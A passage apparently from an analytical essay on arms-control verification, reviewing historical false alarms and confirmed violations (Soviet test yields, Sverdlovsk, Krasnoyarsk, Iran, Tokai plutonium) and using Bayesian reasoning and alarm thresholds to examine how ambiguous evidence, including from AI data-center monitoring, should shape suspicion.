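Even so, when the limit took effect in 1976, the Air Force center that monitored foreign tests began reporting Soviet yields well above 150 kilotons. The Carter administration protested privately, and Moscow rejected the claim. In 1977 the center's scientific reviewers agreed unanimously that its yield estimates needed a bias correction, but they recommended only about half the correction the seismic data suggested because they wanted to be fairly sure of never underestimating a Soviet test. Evernden and Marsh (1987), in *Yields of US and Soviet nuclear tests*, give the official correction as 0.2 and say that the evidence at the time pointed to at least 0.40 for Semipalatinsk.

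With a slope of 0.75, correcting by 0.2 when the true bias is 0.35 inflates every yield estimate by a factor of about 1.6, so a 150-kiloton test is estimated at roughly 240 kilotons. If the true bias is 0.45, the estimate for the same test is over 320 kilotons. The reviewers had reduced the risk of missing a violation, but they had also made lawful tests near the limit look illegal.

Evernden and Marsh used Rayleigh waves, which travel along the Earth's surface and largely avoid the hot rock under Nevada, to check the bias. They estimated the yields of 33 Soviet explosions from P waves and again from Rayleigh waves. Without a correction, the P-wave yields were three to four times as high as the Rayleigh-wave yields. Correcting for a bias of 0.35 made the two estimates agree for Novaya Zemlya, the Soviet Union's Arctic site, and 0.45 did so for Semipalatinsk. A separate method, based on how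 long P waves take to arrive, also gave 0.45 for Semipalatinsk.

Some Soviet tests may still have exceeded the limit. Even with the 0.45 correction, five large explosions at Semipalatinsk had estimated yields averaging about 175 kilotons. Evernden and Marsh thought that rock properties or slight errors in the formulas could explain the excess, but accepted that the tests might have been somewhat too big. The Office of Technology Assessment printed lower figures from the seismologist Lynn Sykes and colleagues, who used a bias of 0.35 and, where they could, averaged the two kinds of wave. In these figures, the six largest Semipalatinsk tests from 1976 to 1986 ranged from 140 to 161 kilotons and averaged 149.7. Because nobody can predict a bomb's yield exactly, the treaty's negotiators had agreed to tolerate one or two slight, unintended breaches a year.

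The Reagan administration repeatedly told Congress that a number of Soviet tests were a "likely violation" of the treaty. Its officials also misdescribed the uncertainty in the estimates. Seismologists at the time described it as a "factor of two", meaning that 95 percent of the measurements of a 150-kiloton explosion should fall between 75 and 300 kilotons. A Pentagon witness told senators in 1987 that a Soviet test measured at 150 kilotons might "with 95 percent probability" have a yield as high as 300, which sounded as if the Soviet Union could safely test at twice the 150-kiloton limit. According to the Office of Technology Assessment, a 300-kiloton explosion had less than one chance in 40 of measuring 150 or below. The chance that three such explosions would all measure that low was about one in 64,000. These odds assume that the errors are random. A bias correction that was too large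 would have hidden the excess in every test, and a government that knew this could have exploited it. The actual correction was too small, which made cheating look more likely than it was.

In June 1988 a congressional committee asked William Burns, then head of the US arms control agency, why the United States called a Soviet violation likely. Burns replied that the United States could not yet verify beyond reasonable doubt that the Soviet Union was complying. That was a reason to be unsure, not a reason to call a violation likely, because the same instruments would have left the same doubt about a country that was testing lawfully.

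About 10 of more than 200 Soviet tests since 1974 had central estimates above the 150-kiloton limit, though the count depends on the estimation method. When the Office of Technology Assessment applied the same method to American tests, it found about as many over the limit. Both results would be expected if the two countries were testing up to the limit and the measurements scattered around the true values.

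Officials also had an argument that did not depend on the bias. The largest explosions at Semipalatinsk grew markedly about two years after the limit took effect, as if the Soviet Union had complied at first and then started to cheat. However, the Soviet Union may simply have moved its high-yield tests there from Novaya Zemlya. It had also offered to let Americans measure explosions at the site, which would have helped them re-estimate all its past tests. A country hiding large violations would have had good reason not to make that offer.

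The two governments carried out such measurements in the Joint Verification Experiment of 1988. The United States exploded a nuclear device in Nevada on August 17, and the Soviet Union exploded one at Semipalatinsk on September 14, each while the other's scientists measured the explosion. The Americans used CORRTEX, a system that relies on an electrical cable lowered into a hole about ten meters from the bomb. The shock wave crushes the cable as it spreads, and scientists estimate the yield from how fast the cable shortens.

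In Nevada, CORRTEX measured the American explosion at 155 to 163 kilotons, according to a *Washington Post* report that van der Vink and Paine cite. Soviet seismologists, whose method the administration had called unreliable, put it at 140. A US ambassador said that the test was clearly below the limit, and he may well have been right, because CORRTEX could be off by 30 percent. The American government was allowing its own test a margin of error that it had refused to allow Soviet tests. In *Comparison of Seismic and Hydrodynamic Yield Determinations*, Sykes and Ekstrom used seismic waves to calculate a yield of 113 kilotons for the Soviet explosion, very close to the measurements at the site. This supported the formulas by which earlier Soviet tests had been judged compliant. The White House concluded instead, in a statement kept by the Reagan Library (1988), that the experiment had shown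 CORRTEX to be effective.

By February 1990, the government's report to Congress said only that "past evidence suggested" that tests had exceeded the limit. The treaty was ratified that December, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation.

Van der Vink and Paine argue that officials exaggerated the uncertainty to delay a ban on all nuclear tests. Neither was neutral, since Paine worked for an environmental group that had helped set up seismic stations in the Soviet Union, and van der Vink had directed the congressional study. They have some good evidence, including a former Pentagon official's remark that colleagues saw it as a virtue that CORRTEX was useless for monitoring a complete ban. But bad faith cannot easily explain the original error, because the reviewers chose the low correction in 1977, under a president who wanted a complete test ban. The charge more likely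 began with excessive caution and lasted because some officials found it useful.

### The tremor under the Kara Sea

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 bans nuclear explosions of any size. Analysts checking compliance need to tell an explosion from an earthquake, which is hard when the signal is weak, but they do not need to measure the explosion's yield accurately.

On August 16, 1997, seismometers recorded a tremor of about magnitude 3.5 in the Russian Arctic. CIA analysts at first told senior officials that it was a nuclear explosion, according to RFE/RL. But in a public statement quoted by Arms Control Today, the administration described an event "with explosive characteristics" near Novaya Zemlya, said it had reached no conclusions, and asked Russia for an explanation. Russia's atomic energy minister, Viktor Mikhailov, called it "an ordinary earthquake", and Moscow demanded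 an apology.

Seismologists can locate a tremor because it sends out both P waves and slower S waves, and the gap between their arrivals grows with distance. Norwegian researchers soon placed this one under the Kara Sea, at least 100 kilometers from the test site, with an error of about 10 kilometers (Ringdal, 1997). They could not determine its depth, which might have ruled out an explosion, because most earthquakes occur deeper than anyone can bury a bomb. The location did not rule out a bomb under the seabed, but the balance of P and S waves resembled that of earthquakes in the region. *Testing the nuclear test-ban treaty* (1997), a commentary in *Nature*, pointed out that data were missing from ARCESS, a Norwegian array near enough to have recorded the high frequencies that best distinguish small explosions. It still praised the monitoring system but criticized the American agencies that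 had used it.

Nilsen (1997) reports that by mid-September a classified US Air Force study had concluded that the tremor was most likely a small earthquake about 130 kilometers from the test site. According to Arms Control Today's *CIA Says Seismic Event Near Russian Test Site Not a Nuclear Explosion* (1997), the government did not rule out a nuclear test until November. A panel of outside experts told the CIA that the event was almost certainly not nuclear, but would not say for certain whether it was an earthquake or some other explosion. The Federation of American Scientists, however, described a strong consensus among seismologists in the United States, Britain, Norway and Canada that it was an earthquake, and feared that the episode would be used against the treaty in the Senate.

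The first CIA judgment was a false alarm. The panel agreed with the CIA that Russia had been conducting weapons-related experiments at Novaya Zemlya that same August. Analysts who knew of activity at the nuclear test site and then saw a tremor nearby probably connected the two, though they were unrelated.

### Anthrax in Sverdlovsk

In April and May 1979, people in Sverdlovsk, an industrial city in the Urals, died of anthrax. American officials suspected that spores had escaped into the air from the city's military microbiology facility, which would have pointed to a breach of the Biological and Toxin Weapons Convention. The Soviet news agency TASS replied in March 1980 with an article called "A Germ of Lying", which blamed tainted meat and accused Washington of trying to speed up the arms race. US analysts quickly dismissed the meat explanation, according to documents published by the National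 Security Archive.

The explanation was plausible, since anthrax was endemic in the area and people do catch it from infected animals. Meselson, who had not yet begun his yellow rain inquiry, wrote a memo on the outbreak for the CIA in 1980 and thought the Soviet account might be right, partly because the epidemic lasted so long. In an interview in Statecraft's *How to catch a lab leak*, he recalls that textbooks gave an incubation time of five to seven days, while new cases in Sverdlovsk kept appearing for about six weeks. If everyone had inhaled spores on the same day, the cases should have stopped much sooner, so a continuing supply of bad meat seemed to fit better.

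The National Interest's *In 1979, the Soviet Union Covered Up a Bio 'Chernobyl'* treats the long run of deaths as evidence for a leak, not against it, because the authorities could have dealt with a bad meat supply quickly. Both arguments sound reasonable, so the timing alone could not settle much. Doctors now know that inhaled spores can lie dormant in the lungs for weeks, which removes Meselson's objection to a leak.

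He also misread a better clue. He had tracked down the tiny villages south of the city where animals had reportedly been infected, and noticed that four of them lay in a straight line. At the time he thought this might be because a highway ran that way.

In 1988 the Soviet scientist Pyotr Burgasov brought autopsy records and photographs to the United States to support the tainted meat explanation. Outsiders could check it in Sverdlovsk itself only after the Soviet Union collapsed. Meselson, Guillemin and colleagues (1994), in *The Sverdlovsk Anthrax Outbreak of 1979*, worked out where the victims had lived and worked. Most had been in a narrow zone that ran from the military facility to the southern edge of the city, and livestock had died farther along the same line. The zone was parallel to the northerly wind that had blown shortly before the outbreak. Tainted meat would have made people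 ill wherever it was sold and eaten, and there is no good reason for those places to line up with the wind. The team concluded that anthrax had escaped from the facility.

A map can show that the spores came from the facility but not why they were there. The purpose matters because the convention allows small amounts of dangerous microbes for protective research such as vaccine work, and people have had to rely on testimony to establish it. Kanatjan Alibekov, a former deputy head of the Soviet biological weapons program, told PBS Frontline that workers at the facility had forgotten to replace a filter in the exhaust system. No Western inspectors had been inside the facility when Frontline published his account.

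The United States was right about Sverdlovsk in 1980 but wrong about yellow rain a year later, while Meselson was wrong about the first and right about the second. Anyone who used one of these cases to decide which side to trust would have trusted the wrong side in the other dispute.

### The radar at Krasnoyarsk

The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972 restricted defenses against nuclear missiles. A large radar can guide interceptors as well as warn of an attack, so the treaty allowed new early-warning radars only on the edge of a country's territory, facing outward. It exempted radars that track objects in space. In the early 1980s the Soviet Union began building a huge radar near Krasnoyarsk, deep inside Siberia, which faced across its own territory. Soviet officials said it was for tracking objects in space.

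The builders could not hide the radar's location or the direction of its antenna, which were visible from above and both wrong for a lawful warning radar. The only real dispute was about its function, and the design offered evidence on that too. According to Gertz, in *Siberian radar facility called most serious ABM violation*, a secret American report of 1984 found that the radar filled "the last remaining gap" in Soviet coverage against incoming missiles and could not track space launches. When the Soviet government took the unusual step of giving Americans a tour in 1987, the Los Angeles Times editorial *Puzzle at Krasnoyarsk* said it was the wrong kind of radar for tracking satellites. It was also underpowered and easy to blind.

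That last point counted against the more alarming American interpretation, that the radar was meant to direct a nationwide missile defense. US intelligence officials quoted in *Radar site in Siberia most critical pact breach* thought it was most likely an ordinary early-warning radar. They supposed that the builders had put it so far inland because a radar nearer the coast would have stood on frozen tundra and been very hard to maintain. They still considered it a violation, and it was one, because the treaty restricted where such a radar could stand, regardless of the reason for choosing the site.

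The Soviet government defended itself partly by accusing the United States. *Considerations on issues relating to “violations” of the ABM Treaty*, a paper in the National Security Archive, complains that the United States had put its own large new radar outside American territory, at Thule in Greenland. Soviet officials knew that their explanation for the Soviet radar was false. Vitaly Katayev, a Soviet arms control official, wrote in a note of December 24, 1986, now in the National Security Archive, that the radar contradicted the treaty because its antenna faced inward. He added that the Americans had received "numerous explanations" about space and disputed them.

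By then Washington had been pressing Moscow about the Krasnoyarsk radar for years. In August 1988 it said it could not conclude any new agreement on strategic weapons or missile defense while the radar existed (U.S. government, 1988). Soviet Foreign Minister Eduard Shevardnadze suggested turning the site into an international space center. The State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation* records that he also offered to dismantle the radar if both countries promised not to leave the treaty for an agreed period. American diplomats looked for a way to let Moscow save some of its investment. One option in the State Department's *Next Steps on Resolving Krasnoyarsk* was to dismantle the radar, put the site to other uses, and issue a joint statement on the treaty.

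Soviet builders stopped work on the radar station in October 1988. A year later Shevardnadze publicly admitted that it was "an open violation", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Soviets Admit Radar Station Violated Pact*. He compared its size to that of the Egyptian pyramids and said that the leadership had needed four years to "sort out matters". Katayev's note, a private admission inside the Soviet government, was by then almost three years old. It did not help American analysts at the time, who had to rely on the radar's appearance, which happened to be enough.

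### Uranium particles in Iran

Iran has promised under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty not to make nuclear weapons, and must declare its nuclear material to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) for inspection. IAEA inspectors sample dust and residue because work with uranium leaves microscopic particles that are very hard to remove. In 2003 they found particles of highly enriched uranium at a pilot plant in Natanz. Enrichment raises the share of the isotope that sustains a chain reaction, and highly enriched uranium can be used in bombs. The agency gave Iran the results on June 11 (IAEA, 2003).

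Iran had denied enriching any uranium. It now said that it had bought centrifuges, the fast-spinning machines that enrich uranium, from abroad, and that the parts had arrived contaminated. The United States alleged that Iran had produced the enriched uranium itself. Melissa Fleming, an IAEA spokesperson, told RFE/RL that the traces were consistent with either account and that the agency did not know where they had come from.

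Laboratory tests could reduce this ambiguity, because particles that had come in on imported parts should match particles on other equipment from the same supplier. In May 2005 Pakistan, where the parts had originated, sent centrifuge components to Vienna for comparison, according to Dawn. By August the agency had concluded that the highly enriched uranium came from the imported equipment, an unnamed Western diplomat told AP in *Nuclear agency tests support Iranian claims*. Reaching that conclusion had taken more than two years and required help from Pakistan, which had its own reasons for embarrassment.

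The match did not explain all the particles. IAEA (2006) says inspectors were still looking for the source of some of the highly enriched particles and some less enriched ones, found at places where Iran said it had made, used or stored centrifuge parts.

Iran had also concealed real work. In October 2003 it sent the IAEA a letter that was supposed to describe the "full scope" of its nuclear activities. The letter omitted Iran's drawings of the P-2, a more advanced centrifuge, and the related research, manufacturing and mechanical testing. The agency's governing board deplored the omission, according to a text reproduced by the Acronym Institute.

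So the American charge about the particles was largely a false alarm, although Iran had broken its promise of full disclosure. Anyone who relied only on the particles would have had to clear Iran in 2005. The board had sensibly asked Iran to suspend all enrichment-related activity "to promote confidence" (IAEA 2004), a request that did not depend on which explanation for the particles was right.

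### The alleged Chinese test of 2020

On February 6, 2026, Thomas DiNanno, the US undersecretary of state for arms control, told a disarmament conference in Geneva that China had carried out a nuclear explosive test on June 22, 2020. He also said China was preparing for tests with yields in the hundreds of tons (Liang 2026, *U.S. Accuses China of Nuclear Test, Preparations*). China and the United States signed the comprehensive test ban in 1996. Neither has ratified it and it isn't in force, but both have said they will not carry out nuclear explosions.

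American officials had voiced suspicions before. PISM's *Alleged Violation of Nuclear Tests Moratorium by China* reports that the head of the Defense Intelligence Agency spoke of preparations at Lop Nor, China's test site in the western region of Xinjiang, in 2019. In 2020 the State Department complained that China was blocking access to data from its seismic sensors. DiNanno's charge was far more specific because it included a date.

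The US released its evidence on February 17 (Brumfiel, *U.S. releases new details on alleged secret Chinese nuclear test*, 2026). Assistant Secretary of State Christopher Yeaw said a station in Kazakhstan had recorded an "explosion" of magnitude 2.75 at Lop Nor, 450 miles away (Aaj News, *US reveals new details of alleged Chinese nuclear test*, 2026). He said the signal fitted neither mining nor an earthquake and was what one would expect from a nuclear test (National Herald, *US official alleges covert Chinese nuclear test in 2020*).

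The organization that runs the test ban's monitoring network said that its data were not sufficient to support the American charge. CTBTO (2026) states that the network detected two very small seismic events that day, 12 seconds apart. The network can identify events consistent with a nuclear explosion of about 500 tons or more, and these were far below that level. The organization's coordinates for the two events are about 60 kilometers apart. If the coordinates are accurate, a single explosion cannot have caused both events, but locations for such faint signals can be very inaccurate.

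The formula for Soviet tests gives a rough sense of scale. With the values that seismologists published for Semipalatinsk (a constant of 4.45 and a slope of 0.75), a magnitude of 2.75 corresponds to only about 5 tons of TNT. That is far outside the range of explosions on which the formula was based, and the rock at Lop Nor may behave differently. DiNanno also said that China had used decoupling, which means exploding a bomb in a large underground cavity so that less of its energy reaches the surrounding rock. If so, the real yield could have been much larger, because a good cavity can make an explosion look tens of times smaller than it is.

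Decoupling can muffle a nuclear explosion, and the Office of Technology Assessment took the technique seriously in 1988. But it makes the accusation harder to check. A weak signal could come from a muffled nuclear explosion, a small earthquake or an ordinary chemical blast, and the last two are common at this size.

CSIS's *Satellite Imagery Analysis of China’s Alleged 2020 Nuclear Test at Lop Nur* found nothing conclusive for or against the charge. Public databases list a larger earthquake that day, of magnitude 4.1, but it was about 200 kilometers from the test site and probably unrelated.

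China called the allegations "outright lies" and said the United States wanted an excuse to resume its own tests, according to New Kerala's *US Accuses China of 2020 Nuclear Test, Vows to Resume Own Testing*. Washington had linked the allegations to its own testing, saying it could not accept tests by others that left it at a disadvantage. A convenient accusation can still be true, as Krasnoyarsk showed, and China would presumably have denied the test whether or not it took place. On the public evidence, a very small nuclear test is possible but unproven. The United States may have better evidence that it has not released.

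### Why these cases cannot give a rate of false alarms

In the table, two accusations were false or unsupported, two were right, one was partly right and one is still open, but this tally depends on which cases are included. Adding yellow rain, the suspected North Korean nuclear site at Kumchang-ri and Iraq's aluminum tubes would make most of the accusations wrong. People remember disputes like these because they caused a crisis or ended surprisingly, while governments settle many milder suspicions in private and never publish them.

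Calculating a false-alarm rate also requires a count of the lawful cases that raised no alarm, and such counts rarely exist. The Soviet nuclear tests come closest to providing one. If all 200 or so tests were lawful and about 10 appeared to exceed the limit, the method wrongly flagged about 5 percent of lawful tests. The share would have been higher with the smaller official correction. Yet the public remembers a single accusation, and because it was wrong, the government's error rate looks like 100 percent.

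These cases exclude violations that nobody noticed, so they can't be used to estimate how often cheating succeeds. Some public disputes were also much easier to resolve than others. Outsiders could map the Sverdlovsk victims because the Soviet Union had collapsed, and Shevardnadze admitted the truth about Krasnoyarsk during a period of unusual openness. Both charges might still be unproven if the old system had survived.

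The cases are not independent either. The United States made all six accusations, and three concerned the Soviet Union in the 1980s, when the same agencies were watching it and often expected it to cheat.

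## How much should an ambiguous sign raise suspicion?

How much an odd photograph should worry a government depends on how likely a breach seemed beforehand and how much better a breach explains the photograph than lawful conduct does. A government that has caught a country cheating before therefore has some reason to be more suspicious of the next odd photograph.

Suppose a government thinks there is a 5 percent chance that a certain data center holds a forbidden training run. It applies a test that flags 90 percent of breaches but also 10 percent of lawful sites, and the test flags this one. The chance of a breach is now about 32 percent, though many people would guess about 90 percent. To see why, imagine 1,000 such sites. Fifty are in breach, and the test flags 45 of them. The other 950 are lawful, and the test flags 95 of those. So 45 of the 140 flagged sites are in breach. The government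 should be far more suspicious than it was, but the site is still probably lawful.

Bayes' rule gives the same answer without the imaginary sites:

odds after the sign = odds before the sign × likelihood ratio

The odds of a breach are the probability that there was one divided by the probability that there wasn't, so a probability of 5 percent is odds of 1 to 19. The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the sign is if there was a breach than if there was none, here 90 / 10 = 9. Multiplying the two gives odds of 9 to 19, which is a probability of 9/28, or 32 percent. A sign with a likelihood ratio of 1 should leave the probability of a breach unchanged, however suspicious it looks. A clean result from this test has a likelihood ratio of 10 / 90, or one ninth.

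| Probability of a breach beforehand | After one flag | After a clean result |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 8% | 0.1% |
| 5% | 32% | 0.6% |
| 20% | 69% | 2.7% |
| 50% | 90% | 10% |

A trusting observer who starts with a 1 percent suspicion of cheating and an accuser who starts at 50 percent can therefore agree entirely about the test and still end up at 8 and 90 percent after one flag. Neither has reasoned badly. Studying the same photograph again won't bring their estimates closer, but more evidence might. After three independent flags, the observer would be at 88 percent and the accuser at 99.9.

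Past disputes don't provide a reliable rate of cheating, so the starting probability is a judgment, and it is sensible to try several values. An analyst can also count the same suspicion twice. If she describes a blurry shape as a cooling tower because she expects cheating, her expectation enters the calculation both as the starting probability and as evidence.

People also disagree about likelihood ratios. In the yellow rain affair, the blood and urine tests may have been positive for 18 percent of alleged victims and 16 percent of controls. The likelihood ratio would then be about 1.1, and a positive result should hardly have raised suspicion. But if every control tested negative, as Katz and Singer reported, a positive result was strong evidence of exposure to the toxin, though not of an attack.

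### Where to set the alarm

Most tests produce a number, such as a temperature or a quantity of electricity, and someone has to choose the threshold above which a reading counts as a flag. Lowering the threshold catches more breaches but also flags more lawful sites. In the example, a lower threshold might catch 98 percent of breaches and flag 30 percent of lawful sites, while a higher one might catch 60 percent of breaches and flag 1 percent of lawful sites. One flag would raise a 5 percent suspicion to 15 percent at the lower threshold and to 76 percent at the higher one.

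The right threshold depends on what the two errors cost. Let F be the extra harm from acting against a lawful party when one could have left it alone, and M the extra harm from leaving a breach alone when one could have acted. If the probability of a breach is p, acting risks an expected harm of (1 − p) × F and doing nothing risks p × M. Acting is better when

p / (1 − p) > F / M

or, equivalently, when p is greater than F / (F + M). If the two errors are equally bad, the government should act once a breach is more likely than not. If missing a breach is nine times as bad, it should act above 10 percent. Someone who starts at 5 percent needs a likelihood ratio above 19 in the equal-cost case, so a single flag from the original test isn't enough. When a missed violation is nine times as bad, anything above 2.1 will do.

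High stakes therefore lower the threshold. In *Can Nuclear Fuel Production in Iran And Elsewhere Be Safeguarded Against Diversion?*, Lyman (2005) makes this argument about plutonium. He points out that people put up with more false alarms at airports after the attacks of September 2001, and thinks nuclear inspectors should accept more too.

The comparison works better for some responses than for others. An unnecessary airport search delays a traveler by a few minutes, while a false charge against a state might end the agreement for everyone. Where high stakes raise F as well as M, the threshold may not change. And if a missed violation were 99 times as bad as a false alarm, the government should act above 1 percent under this rule. Because it started with a suspicion of 5 percent, it would have to act against every site before testing any. That is absurd if acting means making a public accusation,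 but reasonable if it means asking a question. A government needs a separate threshold for each response, as Tucker proposed for chemical and biological weapons.

### Testing every five minutes

A monitor that makes one observation every five minutes makes 288 a day. If it wrongly flags 1 percent of lawful observations, and its errors are independent, it will raise at least one false alarm at a lawful site on about 94 percent of days (1 − 0.99^288), and more than a thousand in a year.

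A report that the monitor flagged the site today is then nearly worthless as evidence. Even if a breach were certain to produce a flag that day, the likelihood ratio would be only 1 / 0.94, or about 1.06. The number of flags is much more informative. A lawful site would average about three a day, whereas a forbidden run that lasted all day and set off the test in 90 percent of windows would produce about 259.

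One remedy is a stricter threshold, but getting down to one false flag a year would require a false-alarm rate of about 0.001 percent per window, and a test that strict might miss most real breaches. Another is to wait for a pattern. The method in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) raises an alarm only when three of five consecutive windows are flagged. With a 1 percent error rate and independent errors, about one in 100,000 stretches of five windows would meet that condition by chance, or roughly one a year. A run flagged in 90 percent of windows would almost always meet it within half an hour.

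But errors in neighboring windows are often related, so the three-of-five rule filters out momentary noise but not innocent causes that last. If a technician shuts down a cooling pump for the afternoon, for example, the readings may look strange until evening, and the rule will then raise an alarm almost at once.

### Signs with a common cause

Two independent flags, each with a likelihood ratio of 9, together multiply the odds of cheating by 81, which would raise a 5 percent suspicion to 81 percent. The ratios can be multiplied this way only if lawful sites that falsely trigger one test are no more likely than other lawful sites to trigger the second.

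Suppose a company adds chips to a lawful data center to serve more customers. The building gives off more heat and draws more power, so both tests flag it for the same reason. How much the second flag should raise suspicion depends partly on how often that test flags lawful sites *that the first test has already flagged*. If it flags 60 percent of them, compared with 90 percent of breaches, the second flag has a likelihood ratio of 1.5. Suspicion then rises from 32 percent to about 42 percent, roughly half of what the naive calculation gives. A third test that measured heat in another way might add nothing.

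One overly small correction inflated all the estimates of Soviet nuclear yields, so ten tests that seemed to exceed the limit were not ten independent pieces of evidence. In its glossary of nuclear inspection terms, IAEA (2022) separates random error, which shrinks as inspectors repeat a measurement, from systematic error, which does not. A second test is usually more useful if a suspicious result would have different innocent explanations than in the first test, even if the second test is less accurate.

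*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) notes that correlation between checks also affects the chance of catching someone who commits several small violations instead of one large one. If all the checks miss the same things, passing five is not much harder than passing one.

### When missing evidence counts

Failing to find something also has a likelihood ratio. If chemical attacks on the scale reported in Laos had a 90 percent chance of leaving at least one munition that somebody would recover, then never finding one should divide the odds of such attacks by ten. The 90 percent is illustrative, but the figure must be fairly high for rockets carrying tons of poison. The test ban monitors' failure to identify a Chinese nuclear test in 2020 changes the odds much less, because it is nearly as likely with a tiny test as without one.

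How much a lack of evidence should lower suspicion depends on whether a breach would probably have left evidence, and whether anyone looked where it would have been. A cheater has some control over this. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* assumes that a rational violator will take the route where detection is least likely. On that assumption, clean results from the strongest checks are little reason to think that nobody has evaded the weakest one.

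Accusers sometimes reply that the lack of evidence shows how well the other side hid it. Good concealment can make missing evidence less damaging to a charge, but the absence of evidence still doesn't support the charge. If finding a shell casing would have raised the probability that an attack happened, then a search that finds none must lower it, at least slightly.

### Missing plutonium

Nuclear inspectors have worked with these problems for decades. A reprocessing plant dissolves spent reactor fuel and separates out the plutonium, which can be used in bombs. The operator measures what goes in and what comes out, and periodically takes stock of what is inside. The difference between the books and the stock is called material unaccounted for, or MUF:

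MUF = (opening stock + additions − removals) − closing stock

MUF should be zero in a store of whole fuel assemblies, which people can count. In a plant that handles liquids and powders, a nonzero MUF is expected, according to the IAEA glossary, because every measurement is slightly off and some material sticks to the equipment. MUF can even be negative, meaning the plant seems to have gained plutonium.

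Inspectors combine the measurement errors into a standard deviation, the typical size of an innocent discrepancy, and usually set the alarm at two or three standard deviations. If the errors follow a normal distribution, a lawful plant's discrepancy will be more than two standard deviations above or below zero in about 4.6 percent of stock-takings, and more than three in about 0.3 percent. The agency generally chooses a small false-alarm probability, such as 1 percent, to limit the number of false leads it must investigate. It also plans inspections to have a 20, 50 or 90 percent chance of detecting a diversion, although the real chance may be lower if the instruments are poor.

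These design figures come from an advisory group, whose guidelines Lyman gives as a 90 to 95 percent chance of detection with a 5 percent false alarm rate. *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* (Cochran 2005) reports that the group submitted its figures in 1977 as provisional guidelines, not requirements.

At a large plant they are very hard to meet. The agency wants to detect the loss of 8 kilograms of plutonium, roughly enough for one bomb, but it expects a reprocessing plant's balance to be uncertain by 1 percent. Lyman cites a 1990 estimate by Marvin Miller of MIT for the large plant then planned at Rokkasho, Japan. With one stock-taking a year, a loss would have to reach 246 kilograms before inspectors had a 95 percent chance of detecting it at a 5 percent false-alarm rate. That figure implies a standard deviation of about 75 kilograms, which the table uses to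 show the effect of moving the threshold, again assuming normally distributed errors.

| Alarm when more than this is missing | Lawful years with a false alarm | Chance of catching a 246 kg loss | Chance of catching an 8 kg loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75 kg | 16% | 99% | 19% |
| 123 kg | 5% | 95% | 6% |
| 150 kg | 2.3% | 90% | 2.9% |
| 224 kg | 0.1% | 61% | 0.2% |

No threshold makes the test useful for detecting the theft of a single bomb's worth. With the alarm set at 123 kilograms, an 8-kilogram theft would trigger it 6.2 percent of the time and innocent error alone would trigger it 5 percent of the time, a likelihood ratio of about 1.2. Someone who thought such a theft 5 percent likely should raise that estimate to 6 percent after an alarm, and lower it only slightly if there isn't one. A loss of 246 kilograms would trigger the alarm 95 percent of the time. Lyman describes this as the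 point at which one could be 95 percent certain of a diversion, but that isn't quite right, because how certain anyone should be after an alarm also depends on how likely a theft was to begin with.

Frequent stock-taking reduces the error in each balance, because less plutonium passes through the plant between balances, but it also creates more chances for a false alarm. If each monthly balance had a 5 percent false-alarm rate and the errors were independent, a plant that obeyed the rules would have at least one false alarm in 46 percent of years. Inspectors introduced a monthly system at Japan's Tokai plant in 1991, and Ehinger and Johnson (2009), in *Lessons Learned in International Safeguards*, report that its results needed regular interpretation and follow-up.

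The agency calls a statistically significant MUF a possible anomaly, meaning something that might result from a diversion, and looks for an explanation. It does not treat even a large MUF as proof of anything. The threshold is low, and crossing it leads only to an inquiry.

### The 206 kilograms at Tokai

In January 2003 the Japanese government announced that the Tokai reprocessing plant had extracted 206 kilograms less plutonium since 1977 than expected. Dawn's *Plutonium ‘missing’ at Japanese N-plant* (2003) reported this as enough for 25 nuclear bombs. It was also about 3 percent of the expected total, since the plant had extracted 6,890 kilograms. The shortfall was the difference between the amount of plutonium that the spent fuel was supposed to contain on arrival, calculated from how the reactors had run, and the amount measured at the plant, so strictly speaking it was not MUF.

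The government denied that anyone had removed plutonium illicitly, and that April it published a breakdown, which The Japan Times' *Tokai plutonium removal figures revised* (2003) reported:

| Explanation | Plutonium |
|---|---|
| Mixed into highly radioactive liquid waste | 106 kg |
| Decayed into other elements during storage | 29 kg |
| Probably stuck in discarded fuel tubes | 12 kg |
| Still unaccounted for | 59 kg |

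The waste figure had the best support. UN News' *Nuclear material in Japan incorrectly measured in past, IAEA confirms* reports that the IAEA agreed with Japan in 1996 to sample the liquid waste, and in 1998 told the Japanese authorities that its measurements differed from the operator's. Finding plutonium in the waste is strong evidence that nobody stole that portion. But Lyman doubts that anyone could have calculated such precise figures, even for the waste, because plutonium is hard to measure in liquid waste and discarded tubes, and the fuel's original composition was uncertain.

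The remaining 59 kilograms was still enough for seven bombs by the agency's measure. But it was only about 0.8 percent of the total, and a small constant error in the reactor calculations could account for it. Ehinger and Johnson found that poor reactor calculations did contribute to such gaps, and that studies of Tokai's records had shown a distinct bias for each type of reactor. Such a bias builds up over 25 years instead of averaging out.

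A theft of 8 kilograms could have gone unnoticed within the same 59, so the accounts alone could not justify the statement by Mohamed ElBaradei, the agency's director general, that he remained confident nobody had diverted any material. The agency had other grounds for confidence, including an inspector on every shift while the plant was running. An inspector watching the equipment is unlikely to be wrong for the same reason as a reactor calculation, so the inspectors' observations added much more to the calculation than a second calculation would have.

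Sometimes the only way to improve a likelihood ratio is to pay for a better measurement. At a separate plutonium fuel plant in Tokai, about 69 kilograms of plutonium was unaccounted for by 1994. Officials said it had collected as dust inside 17 glove boxes, the sealed cabinets in which staff handled the material, according to Nuclear Monitor's *PU no longer unaccounted for?* (1994). That was probably true, but measurements of the dust in place were uncertain by about 15 percent, or some 10 kilograms, so they couldn't rule out the theft of enough plutonium for a bomb. The operator eventually spent $100 million cleaning out and replacing the old boxes, and by November 1996 had reduced the discrepancy to under 10 kilograms.

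Staff at Thorp, a British reprocessing plant, made the opposite error. A pipe leaked liquid containing about 190 kilograms of plutonium, and nobody noticed for eight months. Accountants saw an abnormal difference in their records in March 2005, and it took another month to confirm the leak. Nobody had stolen the plutonium, but the lack of an alarm during those months was very poor evidence that it was where it belonged.

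## How can a false alarm end an agreement both sides want?

Suppose two countries both prefer mutual restraint to a race, and neither has cheated. If a monitoring system wrongly flags one of them and the other leaves the agreement in response, both lose the restraint they wanted. But ignoring flags makes cheating safer, which may also cause the agreement to fail.

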